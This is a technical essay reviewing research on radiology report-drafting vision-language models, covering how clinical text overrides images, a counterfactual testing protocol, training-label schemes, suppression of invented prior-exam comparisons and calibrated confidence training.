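A drafting assistant usually receives text about the patient as well as an image. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the two disagree. Eight models classified 1,000 chest radiographs, half of which were normal, as normal or abnormal.

| Input | GPT-5's accuracy |
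|---|---|
| Matching image and text | 83% |
| Text only | 83% |
| Image only | 67% |
| Original image, text from a patient with the opposite label | 18% |
| Original text, image from a patient with the opposite label | 82% |

The last row counts an answer as correct if it matches the original label, so 82% means that GPT-5 hardly ever changed its answer to fit the new image. A model that ignored the image would get almost exactly these results, since it would be right 83% of the time with matching text and 17% of the time with text from the opposite group. Yet GPT-5 scored 67% from the image alone, so it could extract some information from the radiograph but made little use of it when text was available. Gemini 3 Pro's results were nearly the same, and telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

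The result is less damning if the text already contained the answer. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text in one place as a report of the radiological findings and in another as the clinical indication and history. There is some reason for a model to rely on a radiologist's findings, but a drafting assistant usually has a referral and no report on the current image. The experiment is strong evidence that text can override the image, but weaker evidence about how far a line such as "fever and cough" would do so.

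Restrepo and colleagues also added as many as five earlier reports, such as a knee X-ray and a brain MRI. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, but the accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%. They call these reports irrelevant, although one was an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one, which a radiologist would want to read. Rewording the prompt also changed some models' answers, so a developer should keep the prompt fixed when testing anything else.

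### An earlier attempt to score the levels separately

None of these experiments scores the observation and the conclusion separately for the same image. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *DrVD-Bench* with 7,789 image-question pairs covering CT, MRI, ultrasound, radiographs and pathology. The questions progress from image quality and basic information, through anatomy and lesions, to diagnosis.

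Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, and 12 scored higher on diagnosis than on lesions. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 48% on diagnosis and 41% on lesions. The researchers call this "overdiagnosis without understanding" and suggest that the models learned to match whole images to diagnoses because their training data left out the steps in between.

I doubt these scores show this, because the lesion and diagnosis questions used different images and may not have been equally hard. In another part of the benchmark, each image came with questions at several levels. All five models with published results there scored higher on lesions than on diagnosis, as one would expect if diagnosis is harder.

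The erasure test is more convincing. The researchers digitally removed lesions from CT images and tested whether models recognized that the lesion was gone. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than chance, at 19% and 16%, although they scored 52% and 71% on CT diagnosis. Scores below chance suggest that the models were biased towards a wrong answer, perhaps by an expectation of what such a scan normally shows.

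*DrVD-Bench* is too old for its scores to be used to judge current models. Its division into levels is still useful, as long as the developer asks the model about both the observation and the conclusion on the same image.

### A protocol for testing an assistant

The protocol below combines these methods. The developer runs each case unchanged, runs it again with one input changed, and compares the two drafts claim by claim.

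| Change | Expected effect on observations | Expected effect on conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image without saying so | All disappear, and the draft states that no image arrived | All disappear, because a history alone can't support an imaging diagnosis |
| Swap in another patient's image with the same finding | The finding stays, but its position and size follow the new image | Little change |
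| Swap in an image without the finding | The finding disappears | The diagnosis becomes less likely but may remain possible |
| Erase the region that shows the finding | The finding disappears and the others stay | The diagnosis becomes less likely |
| Erase an equal region elsewhere | No change, unless the region contains another finding | No change |
| Change only the history | No change, including in the hedges | The diagnosis changes if the new history bears on it |
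| Attach no earlier exam | Descriptions of the current image stay, but "new" and "unchanged" disappear | The diagnosis loses only the support that the comparison gave it |

Removing the image is the easiest test and a sensible first one, but the developer should score the draft's content rather than its accuracy. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced radiographs with random noise, the top three systems answered "No" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Those answers were correct whenever the patient didn't have the finding.

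Swapping the image is the best test of whether the assistant uses it. If the report says a finding is present, the developer swaps in an image without that finding and checks whether the statement disappears. To test a negative statement such as "no pneumothorax", the developer swaps in a radiograph that shows one. The new image should match the old one in view and, where possible, in visible tubes and wires, because a model may associate these with disease.

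Erasure works best for a finding with clear edges, such as a nodule, and badly for fluid spread through both lungs. If the developer covers the region with a black rectangle, the correct draft describes the area as not assessable. If software fills the region with normal-looking lung, a radiologist should first confirm that nothing of the finding remains, and the correct draft then doesn't mention it.

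When changing the clinical history, the developer must replace every mention of it, including any in an earlier report. To test the assistant without an earlier exam, the developer must remove both the image and the report from that exam. If the draft still calls a finding "new", the assistant has invented a comparison, which it can learn to do from its training reports.

The protocol also suits pathology. In the hypothetical lung biopsy, replacing the slide with one of normal lung should remove the irregular glands from the description, whatever is on the request form.

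### An example with counts

Suppose a developer collects 100 radiographs with a confirmed opacity in the right lower lung. Every patient has a fever, a cough and a clear earlier radiograph. The assistant reports the opacity in 90 of the 100 drafts, which looks like good performance. The developer then reruns those 90 cases with the changes from the protocol. All the counts are invented.

| Run | Reports the opacity | Concludes "probably pneumonia" | Writes "new" |
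|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| Repeated with nothing changed | 88 | 78 | 74 |
| Image removed | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Swap, same finding | 79 | 70 | 66 |
| Swap, no opacity | 36 | 40 | 29 |
| Opacity erased | 45 | 47 | 37 |
| Equal region erased elsewhere | 86 | 77 | 73 |
| History changed to a routine check without symptoms | 70 | 15 | 58 |
| No earlier exam attached | 88 | 76 | 31 |

The repeated run shows how much the drafts vary by chance. Two opacities disappeared from the drafts although nothing had changed between runs, so a difference of two or three elsewhere in the table could also be due to chance.

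After the swap to images without an opacity, 36 of the 90 drafts (40%, 95% confidence interval about 30% to 50%) still reported one. This swap changed the other 54 drafts (60%), while the same-finding swap changed 11 (12%). The difference of 48 percentage points shows that the assistant uses the image, but it would still have listed an opacity in the findings of 36 patients with clear lungs.

To find out why, the developer can change the history as well as the image. Suppose the same 90 clear images, paired with the symptom-free history, produce only 14 reports of an opacity. The fever and cough then account for a net 22 of the original 36 reports. The other 14 could come from misread images, the wording of the prompt or reporting habits. More runs could separate these causes, for example with a prompt that doesn't mention the lungs.

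The run with a changed history used the original images, so every opacity was still there. Uses of "probably pneumonia" fell from 78 to 15, which is mostly what a clinician would want. Reported opacities also fell, from 88 to 70, which is a fault because 18 descriptions of an unchanged image depended on the patient's symptoms.

The last row is the easiest to judge because the assistant had nothing to compare the image with. The word "new" is therefore unsupported in all 31 drafts that contain it, even though every one of these opacities is new. A developer who scored the drafts against the patients' true condition would mark all 31 as correct.

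These counts describe the assistant's behaviour across many drafts, so a radiologist would still need to check an individual report to find out whether the image supports an opacity it describes.

### Is it wrong to use the history?

A radiologist might object that the protocol penalizes good medicine, since clinical information made radiologists slightly more accurate in the experiments described earlier.

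The objection is right about conclusions, and the protocol already accounts for it, since an assistant that gave the same diagnosis with and without the fever would fail the history test. For observations, the history can lead the assistant to find an opacity that is really there or to report one that isn't, and a single draft can look the same in both cases.

To tell whether the history helps the assistant find real opacities or leads it to report false ones, the developer can add the history to images with and without the finding. Suppose that without any history, the assistant reports an opacity in 70 of 100 radiographs that have one and in 10 of 100 that don't. If adding "fever and cough" changes these counts to 80 and 10, the history has helped the assistant find real opacities. If it changes them to 80 and 30, the assistant has found ten more real opacities but also reported 20 more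 false ones. False reports then make up 30 of 110 reported opacities (27%), up from 10 of 80 (about 13%).

Even the second pattern may be reasonable if most patients with these symptoms have an opacity. But the added statements would be based on both the image and the symptoms, so the label "observation, current image" would be false.

An assistant can keep the benefit of the history by drafting the findings twice, first without the history and then with it. It can label findings from the first draft "current image". If the second draft adds an opacity, the review screen can mark it "added after reading the history" and prompt the radiologist to check that part of the lung before accepting it. This takes extra computing time, and it won't catch sentences that come from reporting habits, because those would appear in both drafts.

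## Preparing training reports that keep observation and diagnosis apart

An assistant learns its reporting habits from the reports in its training data, so developers can correct some of them before training starts. The rewritten impression from the invented case shows what they have to deal with:

> New patchy opacity in the right lower lung, probably pneumonia given the fever and cough.

If a developer pairs this sentence with only the current radiograph, the model can learn "patchy opacity" from the image, but "new" depends on the March radiograph and "given the fever and cough" depends on the referral.

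Radiologists also leave observations out of their reports. One who writes only "pneumonia" has probably seen an opacity and thought it too obvious to mention. A model trained on many such reports learns to name the disease without describing the image.

### Disagreement between reports and images

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) measured how far reports differ from what radiologists see in the images alone. Five radiologists labelled the images from 500 chest radiograph studies for 14 conditions, without the reports or the patients' records, and a majority vote decided each label. A radiologist who saw no images labelled the impression sections of the reports. Across the eight most common labels, the average kappa for agreement between the two sets of labels was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how the researchers counted uncertain labels. For lung opacity it was about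 0.40.

| Condition | Direction of disagreement | Studies | Explanations the researchers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | On the image, not in the report label | 100 | The labelling rules; the opacity seemed unimportant |
| Enlarged heart | On the image, not in the report label | 101 | Intensive care reports often mention it only if it changes |
| Pleural effusion | In the report label, not on the image | 65 | Earlier images showed the fluid; readers use different thresholds |
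| Pulmonary edema | In the report label, not on the image | 49 | The radiologist carried the diagnosis forward from an earlier exam |

Some of this disagreement comes from the method. The report labeller marked only the most specific condition, so it left "lung opacity" blank for a report of edema, and the analysis counted blanks as negative. The labeller also wasn't given the findings sections. The disagreements over effusions and edema are more worrying for a developer, because a model trained on those reports learns to describe something that most image readers didn't see.

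*VisualCheXbert* proposes a remedy, a language model of the same name that reads a report and predicts the labels radiologists would give the image. It learned this from the output of a computer vision model. Its labels matched the radiologists' image labels better than the labels the radiologist assigned from the reports. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.12 to 0.21 higher.

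These labels may be better for training an image classifier, but they are still predictions from text. Because opacities are common in similar cases, the model could add one that the report doesn't mention. A developer who uses these labels should record that they are predictions.

### One sentence in three labelling schemes

The impression from the invented case would produce different records in three well-known schemes:

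| Scheme | Record for the opacity | Record for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Lung opacity: positive | Pneumonia: uncertain |
| RadGraph | "Opacity": definitely present, located at "lung"; "patchy" modifies it | "Pneumonia": uncertain; "opacity" is suggestive of it |
| Lunguage | Opacity: positive, definitive, right lower lung, patchy | Pneumonia: positive, tentative |

CheXpert, a 2019 dataset of 224,316 chest radiographs, uses a rule-based program to label conditions from the impression section of each report. The program labels a condition "positive" if the impression says it is present, "negative" if it says it is absent, "uncertain" if the wording is hedged, and "blank" if the condition isn't mentioned. In the invented case, "no pneumothorax" appears only in the findings section, so the program would leave pneumothorax blank. The labels also omit where the opacity is and why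 the radiologist suspects pneumonia.

RadGraph, from 2021, turns a report into a graph that links words by relations such as "located at" and "suggestive of". The second relation is useful because it connects a finding to the diagnosis it supports. However, RadGraph labels both visible features and diseases as "observations", so a developer can't separate the two by copying its categories.

Lunguage gives each finding a status, a certainty and attributes such as location and severity. Lunguage++ replaces "tentative" with a probability based on its ranking of hedging phrases. But opacity, an observation, and pneumonia, a diagnosis, still go in the same "finding" field.

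A developer could use a lookup table to label most terms in the training reports as observations or diagnoses, starting with the descriptors in the Fleischner Society's glossary. The table doesn't show whether the image supports a particular statement, so the records also need a field for the evidence.

### GreenRFM's yes-or-no visual labels

Large language models can extract labels from reports with a suitable prompt, so developers no longer need to train a separate language model for each labelling task, according to *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025). Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *GreenRFM* to train a model for CT and MRI scans. For each abnormality, the language model assigned 1 if the report stated it, 0 if the report ruled it out, and −1 if the report was uncertain or didn't mention it. Training ignored the −1 labels.

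For comparison, the researchers also extracted 11 visual patterns from chest CT reports, such as "patchy opacity" and "unilateral distribution". They gave these labels no uncertain class because they reasoned that diagnoses are often uncertain, whereas visual findings are typically factual. The language model labeled a pattern 1 if the report clearly described it and 0 if the report didn't mention it or described it inconclusively.

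The certainty labels Rabaey and colleagues published for Lunguage allow a rough test of this premise. The last column leaves out firm negatives such as "no consolidation".

| Finding | Hedged share of all mentions | Hedged share without firm negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 2.2% | 2.2% (7 of 315) |
| Pneumothorax | 1.2% | 20.4% (11 of 54) |
| Pleural effusion | 13.8% | 27.2% (186 of 683) |
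| Consolidation | 15.9% | 46.1% (77 of 167) |
| Pneumonia | 48.7% | 87.0% (214 of 246) |

Radiologists hedge pneumonia more often than they hedge the visible signs. But they are rarely uncertain about consolidation, mainly because they so often rule it out. When they don't rule it out, they hedge it nearly half the time. GreenRFM's visual labels are closer to raw features than "consolidation" is, so radiologists may hedge them less, but "possible patchy opacity" would still be labeled 0, the same as a clear lung. A finding stated without a hedge can also be wrong.

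Treating unmentioned findings as absent affects many more labels. In 29,377 chest CT samples from a Chinese hospital, the language model coded consolidation as uncertain or missing in 80.8%, absent in 17.4% and present in 1.8%. Most of the 80.8% are presumably true negatives, so the mistake may harm a classifier only slightly. When Li and colleagues changed every uncertain or missing label to negative in an abdominal CT dataset, the area under the curve fell only from 0.856 to 0.828. The mistake matters more for a drafting assistant, because "no consolidation" implies that someone looked for it.

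Training on diagnostic labels gave a better area under the curve than training on visual ones (84.8% against 81.3%), but this doesn't show that conclusions are better training material than observations. The 18 "diagnostic" labels include lung nodule, lung opacity and consolidation, which are observations by the definition used here. The test also measured detection of the same 18 abnormalities, which favoured the model trained on them.

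A radiologist checked 565 of the labels by rereading report extracts. The language model had made only three definite false positives. Of the 340 findings that the radiologist considered present, however, it had coded 82 as uncertain or missing. For example, when a report mentioned a renal cyst but not the dark area that a cyst produces on CT, the radiologist counted the dark area as present too. The language model's more cautious coding is preferable if the aim is to separate observation from diagnosis.

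A newer language model with six extra rules raised kappa in this audit from 0.546 to 0.844. The researchers derived the rules from errors in the same sample, so the improvement may be smaller on new reports. One rule codes hedged findings as present, which would remove the uncertainty that a drafting assistant needs to learn.

### Findings inferred from a diagnosis

Lunguage++ adds the kind of finding that GreenRFM's language model left out. For each of 14 diagnoses, radiologists, an oncologist and an AI researcher listed the findings they expected in more than 80% of patients. Heart failure, for instance, leads to an enlarged heart and pulmonary edema, and edema leads to consolidation and then opacity.

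The software merges duplicate findings in a report. It then tries to match each remaining finding to a list by name, location, attributes and imaging view, and adds any findings on the matched list that the report left out. If an addition contradicts the report, the report takes precedence. The software doesn't add findings based on negative ones, because "no pneumonia" doesn't imply "no opacity". Of the 14,049 findings in Lunguage, 2,639 matched a list, and the software added 4,761 more.

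The additions can make scoring fairer. If a reference report says only "pneumonia", a scoring program might count "right lower lung opacity" in a draft as made up, but the expanded reference report would include it. The additions also recover reasoning that the radiologist probably used but didn't write down.

The software adds these findings without analyzing the image. If every diagnosis were right and each added finding had an 80% chance of being present, about 950 of the 4,761 would still be absent. After two inference steps at 80% each, the chance falls to 64%. A model trained on these additions as observations could learn to write "opacity" because the patient has pneumonia, even when early pneumonia doesn't show on the radiograph.

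The probabilities are also unreliable, because each added finding is given the same probability as the diagnosis. In the invented case, the opacity had a 0.9 probability of being real and pneumonia had an overall probability of 0.64. If the report had mentioned only the pneumonia, the software would have given the opacity 0.64 too. That figure leaves out the chance that the opacity is real but has another cause (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27). Rabaey and colleagues acknowledge that giving every finding the same probability is a simplification, and suggest checking the additions against the images.

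Until someone has done that, the developer should tag each addition "inferred from diagnosis" and keep it out of the findings that the model learns to write. The additions could still serve as questions for an image reader, such as "Is there consolidation in the right lower lung?"

### Comparisons with exams the model never received

Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 227,000 chest radiograph reports, for words such as "unchanged" and "stable". They found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. This somewhat overstates how many reports make comparisons over time, since "emphysematous changes", for example, describes the condition of the lungs.

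Their program for deleting such words reduced the count by about 68%, but deletion can damage a report. An editor replacing "Heart size is stable" has to describe the heart's current size, which can come only from the image or another part of the report. In another example, a radiologist wrote that an abnormality might be due to radiation treatment but that a recurrence of cancer couldn't be excluded. The program deleted the radiation explanation and kept the mention of cancer.

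In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) counted how often a model invented comparisons before and after training on edited reports. They had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 reports line by line, rewriting lines that depended partly on an earlier exam. For example, "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". They dropped lines that gave no information without the earlier exam.

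Ordinary training on the edited reports barely reduced the number of lines with a comparison, from 1.34 per generated report to 1.28. The researchers conclude that better data alone isn't enough, but GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the comparisons from the training data. By their count, 23,169 such lines remained in 19,806 reports, or 1.17 per report. The model may have learned that rate, so more thorough editing might have worked.

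Preference training on the same reports worked much better. It rewards the model for making the edited version of each report more probable relative to the original. Three variants reduced comparisons to between 0.28 and 0.42 lines per report. The variant with the largest reduction may have reduced accuracy. In an expert review of 33 cases, 85% of its reports contained a clinically significant error, compared with 64% for the original model. The variant at 0.42 lines also had an error rate of 64%, so it looks like the safer choice.

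Rewriting reports can also create false observations. If "decreased effusion" becomes "effusion is present", the model learns to report fluid that may be visible only to someone who has seen the earlier image. The 65 disputed effusions in Jain and colleagues' study suggest that this isn't rare.

Removing every comparison would also be wrong for an assistant that does receive earlier exams. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, instead trained a model with the earlier studies, the reason for the exam and other context. They then tested it without any of this and searched its reports for 33 comparison terms. Such terms appeared in 10.7% of its findings sections and 25.8% of its impressions, compared with 22.9% and 43.8% for a model trained without context. About a quarter of the impressions therefore still appeared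 to compare the image with an exam that the model didn't have.

A developer can also suppress comparisons with earlier exams when the model writes the report. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's internal activations to steer it away from comparative language. A classifier's score for such language fell modestly on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.237 to 0.189. The software can switch the adjustment off when an earlier exam is available. The method seemed less suited to a second model with a different design.

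The best training set probably contains each case twice, once with the earlier March radiograph and the word "new" in the report, and once without either. The model would then learn when a comparison is justified, and the two versions of the sentence could also serve as a pair for preference training. *TRACE* (2026) provides 79,202 training samples that link changes between chest radiographs to regions of the image, which could be used for the first version.

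### A labelling specification

The following record keeps the information that the existing schemes lose. Each claim gets its own record, and "unknown" is always an acceptable probability.

| Field | What the labeller enters |
|---|---|
| Claim | One claim, with the report's original hedge |
| Status | Present, absent or not mentioned |
| Statement type | Observation, conclusion or context statement |
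| Source | Written in the report, rewritten by software, predicted from the text, inferred from a diagnosis, or marked on the image |
| Support | An image region, an earlier exam with its date, the history, or other claims by number |
| Detection uncertainty | For an observation, the probability that the feature is there |
| Interpretation uncertainty | For a conclusion, its probability if the findings behind it are real |

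Applied to the impression from the invented case, with the probabilities assumed earlier, it gives these records. All four claims have the status "present".

| Claim | Type | Source | Support | Detection | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patchy opacity, right lower lung | Observation | Written in the report | Marked region of the current radiograph | 0.9 | Not applicable |
| 2. The opacity is new | Context statement | Written in the report | Claim 1; radiograph of 14 March 2026 | See claim 1 | Not applicable |
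| 3. "Probably" pneumonia | Conclusion | Written in the report | Claim 1; fever and cough | See claim 1 | 0.7 |
| 4. Consolidation | Observation | Inferred from claim 3 | None yet | Unknown | Not applicable |

Claim 4 shows why the source matters. The rewritten draft left out "consolidation" for lack of support, but automatically expanding "pneumonia" could restore the word without new evidence.

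A claim should become a training target only if evidence supports it and the model's input contains all of that evidence. If the developer leaves the March radiograph out of the input, they must also remove claim 2 from the target report. If the referral is missing, a radiologist who sees only the image should supply a new conclusion, which might be "possibly pneumonia". The developer must leave out claim 4 until someone finds consolidation on the image. If the report doesn't mention a finding, the developer should label it "not mentioned" and never default to "absent".

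Having radiologists mark every observation on the image would be expensive, so a developer could start with a sample. Suppose radiologists who haven't seen the history or earlier exams confirm 95% of the reported opacities but only 60% of the effusions. The developer could then accept most of the opacities as written and have the radiologists focus on the effusions.

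## Training the assistant to reason from findings and state its own confidence

A developer can use a training report containing the words "probably pneumonia" to teach an assistant to write "probably" where a radiologist would. The developer can also measure how often the assistant is right about pneumonia and teach it to report that. People often confuse these aims because both produce a hedge, but an assistant can succeed at one and fail at the other.

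Suppose radiologists who write "probably pneumonia" are right in 75 of 100 cases. An assistant learns to use the phrase in similar cases, but it misreads more radiographs and is right in only 50 of 100. A clinician who gives the phrase its usual weight will be too confident in the assistant's report. To prevent this, the developer has to check how often the assistant's own statements are right, because radiologists' wording doesn't show how often the assistant is wrong.

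### Learning where radiologists hedge

*CURV* (2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, pursues the first aim. It trains a model with 3 billion parameters in three stages.

The model first learns from 112,111 examples to find regions about which a radiologist expressed doubt. For each region, it outputs a bounding box, the name of the body part and the hedged phrase. In one example, the box covers the lower left lung and the phrase is "Bilateral nodular opacities that most likely represent nipple shadows." The radiologist saw the opacities but was unsure what they were. The format has no field to distinguish doubt about what a finding is from doubt about whether it is there, so the model learns to attach both to a place on the image.

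Next, the assistant trains on 2,000 reports in which a language model wrote a "thinking" section between the findings and the impression. These sections teach the assistant to work in a fixed order, from findings through reasoning to a conclusion.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several reports for the same image, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores cover format, medical accuracy, the wording of uncertainty, and coherence. According to the conference slides for *CURV*, the rewards use only the findings and the impression, which leaves the model free to discover its own reasoning. The *CURV* abstract instead describes a coherence reward that includes the reasoning. If the slides are right, this stage does not penalize a "thinking" section that has little to do with the report.

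### Returning to a region when in doubt

*UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach. When the model writes a hedge in its reasoning, it outlines the region concerned, adds pointers to the image patches inside the outline, and then summarizes what it found there. The model has already encoded these patches, so it doesn't get a magnified view.

Reinforcement learning adds a reward for outlining the right region. A separate model scores how well the outlined region matches the summary, and the program subtracts the average score for random boxes of the same size. The subtraction is needed because almost any part of a chest radiograph would match a sentence about a chest.

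The training examples for the second look have a serious weakness, because the text-only language model that wrote the summaries had no access to the image. It worked from a sentence, a phrase from the report, the name of the region and an instruction to confirm, qualify or offer an alternative. Every summary also had to contain a hedge, even when the instruction was to confirm, so the assistant had no examples in which looking again led to an unhedged statement.

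Both models improve on the general model they started from. CheXbert F1 measures agreement with the radiologist's report on 14 conditions, and RadGraph F1 measures agreement on individual terms and the relations between them. Both scores are out of 100 here.

| Model | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the starting model | 37.66 | 4.66 |
| *CURV*, after learning to find hedged regions | 30.75 | 9.95 |
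| *CURV*, after learning the reasoning format | 26.83 | 6.03 |
| *CURV*, after reinforcement learning | 57.12 | 19.54 |
| UR2-MLLM, fully trained | 62.96 | 21.47 |

Nearly all of the gain in *CURV* came from reinforcement learning. With each condition weighted equally, the CheXbert score is only 13.96 for UR2-MLLM and 5.22 for *CURV*, which suggests both do badly on the less common conditions.

It is less clear whether the second look caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues compare their model before reinforcement learning with a version that has no second look, which scores far lower. But five of that version's text scores exactly match those *CURV* published for its second stage. The version without a second look therefore seems to be an earlier team's model, which was also trained on different data.

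The model also isn't good at deciding when to look again. Of the 3,858 test reports, 35.0% needed a second look, presumably because the radiologist had hedged. Before reinforcement learning, the model looked again in 25.5% of reports and caught 25.6% of those that needed it, about what random selection would achieve. Afterwards, it looked again in 51.6% and caught 64.3%, modestly better than chance. But the appendix gives the final rate of second looks as 74.5%. If that figure and the 64.3% are both correct, the model did worse than chance.

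Even a well-timed second look helps only when the uncertainty is about whether a finding is present. In one training example, a hazy lower lung and enlarged lymph nodes "suggest pneumonia", and the model learns to respond by outlining the nodes, although the uncertainty is about what caused these findings.

The trained model imitates radiologists' hedging poorly. It used "appears" 8.11 times per thousand words, compared with 2.03 in radiologists' reports, and "suggestive of" 4.74 times, compared with 0.49. Some of the excess may come from the reasoning sections, which radiologists don't write.

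None of the main scores for either model measures whether the model separates observations from conclusions. The text scores measure shared wording. CheXbert and RadGraph credit a condition wherever it appears, so moving "pneumonia" from the impression to the findings would barely change the result. The closest measure is GPT-4o's grading of the reasoning from 50 reports. UR2-MLLM received 2.06 out of 5 for how well the reasoning supported the impression and 2.56 for placing hedges correctly. Before reinforcement learning, the grades were 2.16 and 2.38. These differences are small and could be due to chance.

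### Scoring the assistant's own confidence

In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) present ConRad, a method that trains an assistant to state its confidence in its own draft as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the researchers divide by ten. They used MedGemma, an open medical model with 4 billion parameters, which writes the findings section from the patient's chest radiographs and the reason for the exam. In one version of ConRad, the model gives a single number for the whole draft, and in another it gives a number after each sentence.

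Training adjusts only the model's confidence ratings. It doesn't teach the model to write a better report, or a safer one with fewer claims, so any change in calibration comes from the ratings.

The ratings need something to be compared with. For whole drafts, this is the GREEN score, for which a language model compares the draft with the radiologist's reference report:

$$\mathrm{GREEN}=\frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings}+\text{clinically significant errors}}$$

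Errors include false findings and omissions. Suppose a reference report lists an opacity, a small effusion and no pneumothorax. The draft matches the opacity and the pneumothorax statement, omits the effusion and adds a rib fracture. It has two matches and two errors, so it scores 2/4 = 0.5. For single sentences, ConRad uses a simpler version called Precision GREEN, which is 1 if the reference report supports the finding in the sentence and 0 otherwise.

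### Why the logarithmic score rewards truthful confidence

Let *s* be the correctness score and *p* the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R=100\,[\,s\ln p+(1-s)\ln(1-p)\,]$$

The reward is never above zero, so the model learns to lose as little as possible. If a draft has a correctness of 0.4, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 × (0.4 ln 0.9 + 0.6 ln 0.1) ≈ −142 |
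| 0.5 | 100 × (0.4 ln 0.5 + 0.6 ln 0.5) ≈ −69 |
| 0.4 | 100 × (0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6) ≈ −67 |
| 0.1 | 100 × (0.4 ln 0.1 + 0.6 ln 0.9) ≈ −98 |

The best choice is the truth, and the slope of the reward shows that this holds for any value of *s*:

$$\frac{dR}{dp}=100\left(\frac{s}{p}-\frac{1-s}{1-p}\right)=100\,\frac{s-p}{p(1-p)}$$

The reward peaks where *p* equals *s*, because its slope is positive below that point and negative above it.

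Each sentence is either right or wrong, so no single sentence has a correctness of 0.4. But if 40% of sentences of a certain kind are right, the average reward over many of them follows the same formula with *s* = 0.4. A wrong sentence with a confidence of 0.9 loses 230 points, while a right one loses only 11, so frequent confident errors greatly reduce the average reward.

A simpler reward would not teach the model to state its confidence accurately. Suppose the reward were the model's stated probability *p* for a right sentence and 1 − *p* for a wrong one. For sentences that are right 40% of the time, the average reward would be 0.4*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.2*p*, which is highest when *p* is zero. The model would learn to state 0 for anything less likely than not and 1 for everything else.

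### What ConRad achieved

| Measure | Untrained model | ConRad |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reports: ECE | 0.642 | 0.106 |
| Whole reports: correlation between confidence and GREEN | 0.136 | 0.431 |
| Sentences: ECE | 0.438 | 0.239 |
| Sentences: area under the curve (0.5 is chance) | 0.558 | 0.633 |

The untrained model was extremely overconfident. Its calibration error implies an average confidence of about 0.9 in drafts whose average GREEN score was about 0.26. ConRad mostly fixed this, and the improvement carried over to radiographs from another source, where the ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.034 without further training.

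The correlation is more informative than the ECE, because an assistant that gave every draft a confidence of 0.25 would also have a low ECE. A correlation of 0.431 means that the stated confidence accounts for about 19% of the variation in GREEN scores, which gives a department a limited basis for choosing which drafts to check first. A confidence of 0.3 is a forecast of the draft's GREEN score, not a 30% chance that the report is correct.

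A small network that predicted GREEN from the model's internal activations did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.121 and a correlation of 0.372. A developer with access to the activations could use this network instead. This would also avoid asking the model for a rating, which lowered the average GREEN score from 0.283 to 0.257 before any training.

The results for sentences are weaker. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested what would happen if a program kept only the sentences with high ratings:

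| Sentences kept | Number | Share that the reference report supports |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| Rated 6 or higher | 4,634 | 47.1% |
| Rated 8 or higher | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| Rated 10 | 53 | 64.2% |

The share rises with the rating, but fewer than two-thirds of even the sentences rated 10 were right. Keeping only sentences rated 8 or higher would discard about 1,480 of the 2,660 supported ones. The researchers sensibly recommend flagging doubtful sentences for review instead of deleting them. But a radiologist who checked only sentences rated below 8 would read two-thirds of the text and still miss about a quarter of the unsupported statements.

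An "unsupported" sentence may still be correct, since a radiologist may have seen an opacity and left it out of the report. The researchers therefore also asked three raters to score every sentence in 50 drafts from "reject" to "accept". ConRad's confidence correlated with the average rating at 0.268, compared with 0.069 for the untrained model. With only 50 drafts, the 95% confidence interval for 0.268 runs from about zero to 0.5. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't justify the researchers' description of the scores as "well aligned" with clinicians' judgment.

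ConRad also gives each sentence only one number. A rating of 6 for "Right lower lung opacity, probably pneumonia" could reflect doubt about the opacity, its cause, or whether the reference report mentions either. The model receives the reason for the exam, so a fever listed there could raise the rating of a sentence that describes only the image.

A hedge combined with a rating is also ambiguous. "Possibly pneumonia", rated 9, could mean that the patient almost certainly has pneumonia, or that a radiologist would almost certainly write "possibly". A developer can avoid this by having the assistant rate the bare claim, "pneumonia", and letting software choose the hedge from the short list with printed percentages.

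### A reward with two scores

In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) have already trained a model to describe an image, reason about it, and then state separate confidence ratings for what it sees and how it reasons. However, they used general images and mostly mathematical questions.

When the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, asking for two confidence scores instead of one barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE), which went from 0.167 to 0.164. Adding a separate reward for the visual score and a larger penalty for doubtful visual words in wrong answers lowered it to 0.098.

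Xiao and colleagues had no labels for whether the descriptions were correct, so they hid 80% of the image and measured how much the model's predicted words changed. They treated a description as more certain if the change was large and the model spread its probability over few words. This is a reasonable test of whether the model uses the image, but a model can use an image and still misread it. A description that mistakes a skin fold for an opacity might easily be rated as certain.

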